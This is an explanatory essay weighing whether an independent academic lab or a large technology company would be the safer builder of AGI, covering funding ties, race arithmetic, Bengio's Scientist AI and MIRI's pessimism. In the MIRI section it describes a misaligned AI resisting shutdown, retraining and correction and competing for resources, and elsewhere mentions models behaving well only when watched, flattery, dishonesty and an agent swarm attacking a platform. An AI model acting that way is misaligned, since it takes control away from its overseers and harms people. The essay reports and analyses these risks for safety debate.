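# Whether AGI Built by an Independent Academic Lab Would Be Safer Than AGI Built by a Large Technology Company

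## What the question compares, and what "safer" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Large technology companies are the closest to building one, and some people would prefer a different developer. They usually propose a university team with no commercial or military ties, which they expect to take more care because it would have nothing to sell and no rival to beat. Sceptics answer that such a team would have less money for safety work and weaker security, and that it could not reach AGI without acquiring the ties it set out to avoid. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "AGI", "independent" and "safer" mean. Each term covers several things, so people who use them differently can easily misunderstand each other.

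### The system and its possible builders

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare the companies' definitions. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The choice matters because some definitions rule out one side of the comparison. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A lab that sells nothing could never meet that definition, however capable its system, but it could meet Google DeepMind's.

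*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition, arguing that human cognition is not really general and that "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as walking. That omission matters little for a question about danger, since planning, persuading and writing software are all cognitive. Measurement is the bigger problem. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a well-educated adult as the standard, split cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, though both models are now old. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is among those who have speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he updated in February 2026, regards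 all such announcements as personal opinions until researchers share a measure.

A large technology company is a firm that trains the most capable AI models with billions of dollars of its own or investors' money. This includes younger firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Borderline cases are a matter of judgement. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology firms' funding of academia with that of tobacco firms, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) chose their list of "Big Tech" firms by discussion and a vote, including OpenAI but not Oracle.

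An independent academic lab is a university-based research team with no funding, computing power, ownership or contracts from industry or the military. This standard is demanding, and in practice a lab can meet some parts of it but not others. The five ties to look for are funding, computing power, staff, ownership of results, and customers.

### Five ties

Funding is the easiest to count. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked the acknowledgements of papers at ten top AI conferences and found that about 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 credited industry money and 51% credited public or non-profit money. Both figures are lower bounds, since they depend on authors naming their funders. Ties to industry look much more common when one counts people instead of papers. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford,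 Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from Big Tech. Including graduate fellowships and past jobs raised the figure to 125 out of 148 (84%). They could not classify over 40% of the faculty, and all four universities are elite, so the average department may well have fewer ties. Neither study isolates military money, and Gnewuch and Ruas put defence agencies in the same "public" category as health institutes.

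Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. A lab can refuse a company's money and still train on a company's machines, on terms the company sets. It can avoid those terms by using public machines. The largest self-supervised model that Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) could attribute to an academically led team in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* was trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. It used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

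The definition above omits staff ties to companies, which are probably the hardest ties to cut. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) describes companies hiring away professors and sometimes entire research groups. The Computing Community Consortium's *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes a subtler arrangement, in which AI professors increasingly kept their university posts while taking extended joint appointments at companies. A lab staffed by such professors could still have no company money in its accounts.

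An academic lab's independence also depends on who owns the result. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the usual route from a discovery to the university's technology transfer office, which decides whether to seek a patent, and then to a licence or a start-up. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's rise, began as graduate work at Stanford, which patented it. A lab building AGI could stay clear of industry throughout the research and then hand the system to a company once it was finished, when a commercial tie would be most harmful.

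Customers are easy to confuse with funders, and a funder can become a customer, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did in American AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. For the first 10 to 15 years, the leading academics could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Later, DARPA moved towards applied research with military uses.

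### Three risks

Whether one AGI is "safer" than another depends on three dangers. The first is that the builders lose control of a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims they did not intend. The second is that someone steals or misuses the system. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run and alter the model. The third is that the builders or their funders keep control of the system and use it to gain power over other people.

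A builder can do well on one of these and badly on another, and sometimes a single policy, such as openness, helps with one and hurts another. Chesterman and Loy want universities to require researchers to release code and data, except where a rule forbids it, so that others can trace and test their claims. Applied to AGI, this would help against misalignment, because many more people could look for faults. But if the lab also published the weights, anyone who wanted to misuse the system could get it, and the lab could not take it back.

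Developers mostly choose secrecy over openness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, counts 95 notable models in 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of them. The report notes that outsiders then struggle to reproduce results, audit development or check safety claims. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also leaves a very capable system in the hands of a few insiders, which people worried about concentrated power want to avoid.

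A university lab with no shareholders, company or army behind it still carries the power risk, because it depends on outside funding, most likely from a government. Chesterman and Loy observe that recent events in the United States showed how research funding can be used to enforce ideological compliance at universities. A government willing to do that over campus politics would have a far stronger motive to use funding as leverage if a university had an AGI.

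So two people can agree on every fact about both builders and still disagree about which is safer, because one mainly fears misaligned systems and the other mainly fears theft.

### Two questions

Two questions are also easy to confuse. One is which builder would leave people safer, assuming somebody builds AGI. The other is whether backing an academic attempt now would lower the total risk, given that companies go on building. The answer to the first doesn't settle the second, as the following example with made-up numbers illustrates.

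Suppose that AGI from a company carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and AGI from an academic lab only 10%. On the question of who is the safer builder, the lab wins easily. Now suppose that a well-funded academic attempt has a 5% chance of getting there first. The total risk becomes

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.5%

which is a gain of half a point. But the companies may react to a new competitor, or make use of what the lab publishes. If they hurry, and their own risk rises to 21%, the total comes to 20.45%, and backing the safer builder has made things worse. The break-even point is a rise to about 20.5%, so a very small reaction is enough to wipe out the benefit.

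The reverse can happen too. If the academic lab's risk is 30%, but its published safety research lowers the companies' risk to 19%, the total risk is 19.55%. The attempt was then worth backing even though the lab would be the more dangerous builder.

The sum also assumes that the first AGI determines the total risk. If a company finishes its own system a year after the lab does, people face the risk from the lab's system and then much of the risk from the company's, unless the lab's system makes the later one safer. Anyone who recommends an academic project as a safety measure should therefore explain what companies would do after the lab succeeds.

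### How AI research moved to companies

The common description of AI as an academic field that industry took over is roughly right for the last twenty years but rather misleading for the first fifty.

Companies were involved in AI research from the start. Claude Shannon, who wrote two founding papers on computer chess in 1950, worked at Bell Laboratories, and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester was one of the four proposers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, and the firms paid their own researchers. IBM's interest then cooled, and by about 1960 an internal report was arguing against broad support for AI. By then the armed forces were funding the research. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force paid for almost all of the work on Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. MIT's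 AI project began in 1957, when the director of a military-funded laboratory promised two young mathematicians a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. From 1962, DARPA funding turned MIT, Carnegie and Stanford into large centres of AI research.

The same pattern held for neural networks, the technique behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart developed their approach at universities, and the Association of American Universities says their discoveries depended on sustained support from the Department of Defense and civilian science agencies.

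In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream AI turned from general intelligence to narrower problems. Wang dates AGI as a separate research field to 2006, when its founding book appeared and around 40 people attended a workshop. For a few years AGI was an eccentric minority interest, so pursuing it cost little money.

Academia and industry had roughly equal parts in AI research until the early 2000s, according to *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood's article on work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Industry took the lead as AI systems grew in scale. Over two decades the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 20% to about 70%. From the early 2010s the compute used in training doubled about every six months, and companies could pay for it. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for compute among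 their contemporaries. Academic labs built around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% a decade later. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia alone.

Strictly independent academic labs hardly appear in this history. The university groups that made AI's early breakthroughs were mostly funded by the military, and many of their successors have had company funding or company jobs. The question therefore compares an existing kind of organisation with one that would largely have to be created.

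### What can count as evidence

The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and four kinds are available. The first is race models, which are mathematical models of rival builders who each choose between speed and safety. They can show when rivalry leads builders to cut corners, but the builders in them are usually interchangeable, so the models are relevant to universities only if a university would stay out of the race. The second is the conduct of existing companies, which shows how one of the two kinds of builder actually behaves, though mostly with systems short of AGI. The third is universities' record in other hazardous research, such as work on dangerous pathogens, though a pathogen is not much like software. The fourth is surveys.

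For its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, searched public sources for every project that aimed at AGI. It found 72, in 37 countries, and recorded each one's institution, goals, military connections and engagement with safety. One cluster consisted of corporate projects that were active on safety and had the stated goal of benefiting humanity. Another consisted of academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and were not active on safety.

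This result appears to count against academic projects, and it is one of the few direct comparisons anyone has made, but the evidence is weak. The researchers relied on what projects published about themselves, and they noticed that corporate projects seldom stated profit as a goal, which is hard to take at face value. Their coverage was also incomplete. The institute's first survey found 45 projects in 2017, but the later one put the true number for that year at 70 or more. The data are six years old, and an academic team that ignored safety in 2020 may have been far from building anything dangerous.

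## The case that an academic lab would be safer

The case for an academic lab rests on incentives. A company that finds a fault in its AGI has strong reasons to continue anyway, and a university lab would have fewer. The case can't rest on academics' past interest in safety, because GCRI found a cluster of academic AGI projects that were not active on safety. The argument from incentives has five premises, each of which leads to a testable prediction.

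### Five differences in incentives

An academic lab has no investors waiting for a return and no launch date, so it loses less from a delay than a company does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion US dollars. A firm that expected to capture 1% of that would lose roughly $400 billion from a month's delay, if it discounts future income at 5% a year. A university team could use the month for further tests and lose mainly some credit for being first. The extra testing would reduce the risk of misalignment by giving the builders more chances to catch it. If academic labs do lose less from delay, we would expect companies to cut testing short when a launch or a rival is close, and academic teams to hold back results when they find a problem.

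A professor's salary doesn't depend on releasing a system, which should also make it easier to stop building one altogether. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. NDTV's *The Insider's Warning*, an opinion piece about his resignation, quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". An academic lab would have no financial reason to join that race, so it could abandon a system that looked misaligned. Evidence for this would be university teams that dropped promising work, without being ordered to, because of a danger they had found themselves.

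Coxon's account also exposes a weakness in this premise. He says each person at Anthropic fears that someone less scrupulous will take over if they hesitate. A professor can have the same fear, since it has nothing to do with salaries. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of his early work at universities, on why he spent his career on a technology he came to fear: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

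Peer criticism is another protection against misalignment. University researchers normally publish their methods, and other researchers build reputations by finding mistakes in them. A company's outside critics have much less to work with. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), an essay with Bharat Chandar, points out that OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public can. Most outside critics are therefore testing older systems. If peer criticism works as intended, outsiders should find serious faults in academic systems before anyone relies on them, and the builders should then fix or drop those systems. The lab could publish its methods and test results while keeping the weights secret, but then its peers could not run the model to check the results.

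The lack of a military customer affects the power risk. An army would pay for an offensive advantage, and a company with a defence contract has a reason to supply one. In 2018, 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of their technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, are not fully reassured by this, because the employees had no real vote and management could reverse the decision at any time. A lab that accepts no military contracts avoids this incentive. If the premise holds, such a lab would be expected to do no work whose main use is offensive and to give no armed force access to its system that others lack. However, a state could still demand the finished system without a contract.

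Finally, an academic team would be small. In a team of fifteen, one person who notices something odd in a training run can probably get the run stopped. In a company with thousands of staff, the same person may be several managers away from anyone with the authority to stop it. This argument also concerns misalignment. If it is right, academic labs should change their plans after a single objection, while companies should do so only after many.

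Being small probably isn't enough to make a lab safer. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that objections from company staff, journalists and advocates have achieved a lot for the effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. On that account, an objector's influence depends on being hard to replace, and a doctoral student who needs a professor's reference would have little. Small teams also exist outside universities. Clifton and colleagues note that OpenAI had only 150 employees when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, and an even smaller group controlled GPT-3, then its most advanced language model. They criticize OpenAI for this because so few people were deciding for everyone else. The same objection would apply to a small academic team.

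### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, has proposed the most developed alternative to the companies' approach. His proposal extends the argument from incentives, because a lab with nothing to sell could choose a different kind of system as well as test it for longer.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues blame the rush to build autonomous agents on competition between companies for profit and between countries for military supremacy. They compare this competition to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both sides risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. But they also blame the desire for power and people's tendency to believe that whatever suits them is right, and a university would not protect against either. They also argue that only global coordination can end such a race, so adding a careful new lab would not be enough.

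LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It contrasts this system with today's assistants, which companies train to please users. Such training rewards a model for the effects of its answers, which can produce flattery and unintended goals.

In the first of the design's three stages, software sorts the training data into facts and claims. It records measurements and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as something a particular person said in a particular context. For example, it records a forecast that temperatures will rise by 1.5°C only as a forecast someone made, leaving open whether it is true.

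Next, a model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. If P₀ is the probability it starts from and Dₙ is a dataset of n observations, the Predictor approximates

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability that statement y is true in context x, given the data. Nothing in the training depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. The designers call this consequence-invariance, and LawZero explains it with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. Training that rewarded correct forecasts of events the Predictor could influence might reward the same trick. Training on a fixed dataset gives no such reward.

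In the last stage, ordinary code that people can inspect decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀). It withholds the answer when

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. If the chance without an answer were 1%, which is a made-up figure, the difference would be about 3.7 in natural logarithms. Any threshold below that would block the answer.

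*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A disaster would get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many queries. If a disaster needs 20 such errors, and each independently has a 10% chance, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. A hidden goal could coordinate the errors, but the training never directly rewards one. The actual theorem is more general than this example, and the argument depends mostly on its assumptions that dangerous Predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training does not happen to concentrate on them.

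The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute, or people who misuse an honest Predictor. The paper sets requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio's optimism rose "by a big margin" over the previous year because of this line of research, but a working system at the scale of the most capable existing models would be much better evidence.

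Scientist AI is mainly a defence against misalignment. A thief with the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail, and the 2025 paper describes how someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. The design also doesn't require an academic builder. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying he wants to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at full scale. If he persuades a company, the safer design would have a commercial builder.

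Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the system. LawZero (2025) said that its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures, and that people should develop AI as a global public good. It grew out of Mila, a non-profit AI institute that Bengio also founded, and had over 15 researchers at launch. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), he expected the first $30 million to pay for about 18 months of basic research. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, whose ministers spoke of technological sovereignty, and named the chipmaker Nvidia among its donors. LawZero falls outside the definition of an independent academic lab because it is a non-profit with government and industry money.

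### Critics who want other owners

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI designs for decades, complains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that the firms building the leading AI systems generally did not consider ethics while training them, and made adjustments only after problems became public. He sees little reason to expect better if one of those firms reached human-level AGI. He also fears that the first AGIs will grow out of systems that pursue the goals of their "military or corporate creators" without question. His complaint about late adjustments predates the leading companies' published safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require, so it needs checking against the companies' more recent conduct.

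Goertzel's remedy is a decentralised network that many parties own, such as his own SingularityNET project. Clifton and colleagues favour a similar arrangement in which members vote on what to fund and who may use the results. They admit that if members had to vote on a discovery that could lead to AGI, any of them could leak it. Both proposals reflect the same suspicion of companies as the case for an academic lab, but they would spread control much more widely than a university lab would.

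Other writers want more public control over the companies. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why the firms that gain from moving first should also decide when a capability is too dangerous to release. They observe that universities increasingly depend on private firms for models, compute and data. Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the expertise to govern AI as professors leave for the companies. That is a reason to keep independent experts at universities, but they could provide this expertise without building an AGI.

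The leaders of two British university labs come closer to the academic position, since they intend to build new kinds of AI with public money. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* quotes both. David Barber of University College London promises open-source models that would make Britain less dependent on a few providers. Jakob Foerster of Oxford wants AI that is more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs". Neither says much in the article about catastrophic risk. Foerster also says that Britain can't win the global AI race just by outspending the largest companies, and offers his lab as a different route. A university lab that sees its work this way may feel pressure to compete even without investors.

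### Public trust

Americans have shown some trust in academic AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults about whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers ranked first, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The US military followed at 49%, and Facebook came last.

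This is weak evidence about safety. The survey is eight years old, and its respondents were judging reputations. None of them had seen an academic AGI, and few could have known how well a university lab protects its weights or tests its models. The military also scored about as well as universities, which complicates the academic case. If public confidence were a good guide to safety, an army would be about as safe a developer as a university, and avoiding military ties would make a lab almost no safer.

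## The case for large companies, and the case against both

Some of the companies building AGI say they are also making it safer. They say they have the most capable models to study, money, millions of users and a business to lose, all of which a university team would lack. A more pessimistic group thinks it hardly matters whether a company or a university team builds AGI, and others would have a government or an international laboratory build it.

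### Access to the most capable models

Anthropic treats this argument as a major reason for its existence. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. First, the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. Third, researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. A footnote adds that sending prompts and reading answers, as a customer does, is not enough, because researchers need the model itself to retrain it or trace how it reaches its outputs. Anthropic concludes that it has to build its own.

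In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument suits his company, but it is plausible, because nobody can properly test a defence against skilled deception on a model incapable of it.

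*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes critics who regard the argument as an excuse to build more capable AI for profit and status. Motives aside, the argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they need to own or sell them. Amodei himself now wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Some safety research doesn't need frontier models. Anthropic planned to study deception by deliberately training it into small models, because training it into a powerful one would be dangerous, and a university could run those experiments too. An academic lab that built AGI would also have its own frontier model, though it might lack the years of practice on earlier ones.

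Anyone who accepts the argument also has a safety reason never to fall behind. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and names running short of compute and botching a major training run as risks. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a lab that thinks this way from one that just wants to win. Anthropic did hold back its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, and used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

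### Money and users

Safety research on large models needs a lot of compute. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that companies share compute, partly because smaller labs may otherwise neglect safety for lack of resources. A rich company doesn't have this problem. A hypothetical firm that spent $20 billion a year and put 5% of that into safety would have $1 billion a year for it, several times the C$300 million LawZero has announced in total.

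But that firm would spend nineteen times as much on everything else, including more capable models, so its safety research could fall behind even as its safety budget grew. Amodei similarly wrote in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities. Large revenues also come with investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

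A large company's millions of users also help find faults, because they will try things that no tester thought of. Anthropic argued in 2023 that developers can't plan in advance how to find every safety problem and have to improve their methods through repeated attempts. By then developers had found bias, dishonesty, flattery and "a stated desire for power" in their models. A university lab with few users would probably find such faults later.

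This only works for faults that people survive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues in *The Problem* that repeated failure and correction have made today's systems usable, but that developers can't learn this way from a mistake that kills everyone. A catastrophe could also begin before any customer uses the model, either during training or while only the developer's staff are using it, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The incident that most alarmed Amodei in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation and involved no customers.

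### Something to lose

A large company has a reputation and a lot of property to lose. An accident could bring lawsuits and regulation and drive customers away, so its shareholders should want some caution. Felstead accepts that market demand or fear of regulation may give firms some profit motive for safety, but thinks fierce competition can distort their calculations.

The calculation would be wrong even without competition, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. An extra month of testing would cost the firm $5 billion and lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To the firm, the month is worth

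0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

so it skips the tests. To everyone together the month is worth $100 billion, twenty times its cost. The numbers are invented, but the gap is real for any disaster that costs more than the firm could pay. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be nobody to sue it.

A university doesn't bear the full cost either, and it has less to lose. The same month of testing is worth only $10 million to a university worth $10 billion. A small team could easily run the tests for less, but a team paying for an enormous computer cluster might not. The academic advantage could therefore shrink as the project approached the scale that AGI requires.

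### Competing to be safer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues that competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers can easily spot a rude chatbot but not a misaligned system that behaves well whenever someone is watching. Forethought doesn't claim to know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

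In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this "Race to the Top" works through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, so the only evidence is his own account. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

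Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, given that Amodei's company is currently winning.

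In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for any model above a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release. If this worked, it would make companies safer without replacing them. It should also apply to universities, since the requirement depends on compute, not on who builds the model.

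### The argument that no builder is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject both academic labs and large companies as builders in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, applies the title's warning to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A superintelligence is far more capable than people, whereas an AGI only has to match them. MIRI explains its reasoning in *The Problem*, which it wrote independently of the book.

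The first step is that AI will not stay at human level for long. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player. Developers can give an AI more computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and an AI as good as human researchers could help build its successors. If this is right, superintelligence will soon follow AGI, whoever builds it.

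Next, MIRI argues that such a system will pursue goals. To finish a long project, it has to keep adjusting its plans to unexpected events until it reaches the target. The chess program Stockfish already does this in its games, without human-like desires. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, so they train for this persistence.

An AGI's goals will probably be wrong. Developers choose a learning algorithm, which produces a network they mostly don't understand. They can reward behaviour they see, but very different goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproducing and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

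A system with the wrong goal would then have a reason to resist correction, because shutdown or retraining would stop it from reaching that goal. It would also come into conflict with people over resources and influence, which help with almost any goal.

Finally, developers could not rely on trial and error, because many of the problems would first appear in systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

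Profit plays almost no part in this argument. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." A well-intentioned professor would use roughly the same training methods as a company and get roughly the same result.

Still, the builder matters somewhat more than the book's title suggests. One of MIRI's reasons for expecting AGI to have the wrong goals is that labs and researchers aren't tackling the problem seriously, and a better lab could do so. MIRI also expects that safe designs are possible in principle, but not that anyone will find one soon. A lab prepared to wait decades for one would be much safer than a lab that wasn't. A builder could also try to avoid the second step by building a system without goals, as Bengio proposes.

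Other critics dispute the last step. They argue that developers may learn a lot from failures in weaker systems before the first critical attempt. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster isn't fixed and that the right choices could make it very small. In his September essay, he said that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce it.

How much the builder matters therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic described three scenarios in 2023. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a large scientific effort can prevent catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control such a system and nobody should build it. Suppose that catastrophe is certain in the pessimistic scenario and doesn't happen in the optimistic one, and that a careful builder lowers the risk in the intermediate scenario from 60% to 20%. Two people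 with different beliefs would get these results:

| Pessimistic | Intermediate | Optimistic | Risk with a careless builder | Risk with a careful builder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The first person has little reason to care who builds AGI and a very good reason to want nobody to build it. For the second person, choosing the safer builder halves the risk.

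The table leaves out the possibility of stopping. Even in the pessimistic scenario, a builder that stopped in time would be safe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic warned in 2023 that the pessimistic scenario may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A builder would then have to stop on weak evidence, which would probably be easier for a lab with nothing to sell.

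### A single government project

One proposal is to replace both builders with a single project run by the US government. It would end the rivalry between American companies and could draw on the state's money and security services. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) stresses security, claiming that private labs are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, especially by China. A university building AGI would also need protection from these threats.

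In her report, Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to recommend seven safety features to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the project is a good idea.

| Feature | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a listed dangerous capability appears |
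| Pause protocols | Work stops above set risk thresholds, staff or leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage requires a case that it is safe |
| Board oversight | Technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject key decisions such as training a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
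| Geopolitics division | Specialists track foreign projects and plan for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an internal power grab |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty limiting AI, possibly through controls built into chips |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in AI research, and the project plans how to use them for safety work |

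Several of these features would help the employee who notices something odd but has no authority to stop the training run. The first would require the project to resolve complaints as well as record them, and would let a representative speak for the person complaining, who could then stay anonymous. A doctoral student worried about a reference could also use this protection. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

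The project would have its own problems. Hastings-Woodhouse expects its ultimate goal to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries, so it would replace a commercial race with a national one. Forethought warns that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China could find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, and that China might speed up in response. Thieves would also have more reason to target a single project, although it would be harder to steal from.

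Forethought worries most about concentrated power. With no competing project, fewer outside experts could discover that someone had secretly trained the system to be loyal to them. The project could adopt checks and balances, but it might ignore them once it held enormous power. Forethought tentatively guesses that one project would be worse than several. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone closer to MIRI's higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. A government project is also nearly the opposite of what people want if they favor an academic builder for its lack of military ties.

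### An international laboratory

Other proposals take as their model CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states funds jointly. Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, interviewed the founder of an AI organisation who wanted the world's governments to finance and build a shared AI supercomputer. A jointly funded AI laboratory would have no shareholders and much more compute than a university. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says that CERN's founding treaty gives it legal immunities and direct payments from governments, which leave it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory. A similar treaty for an AI laboratory would reduce the risk, which a university faces, that a single government uses its funding as leverage.

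The proposals differ greatly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who favours a version of the idea, lists unsettled choices such as how far the laboratory would replace existing companies and how it would commercialise its results. If the laboratory worked alongside the companies, they could keep racing. If it replaced them, governments would have to ban AGI development everywhere else, and one institution would hold all the power, though several governments would share control of it.

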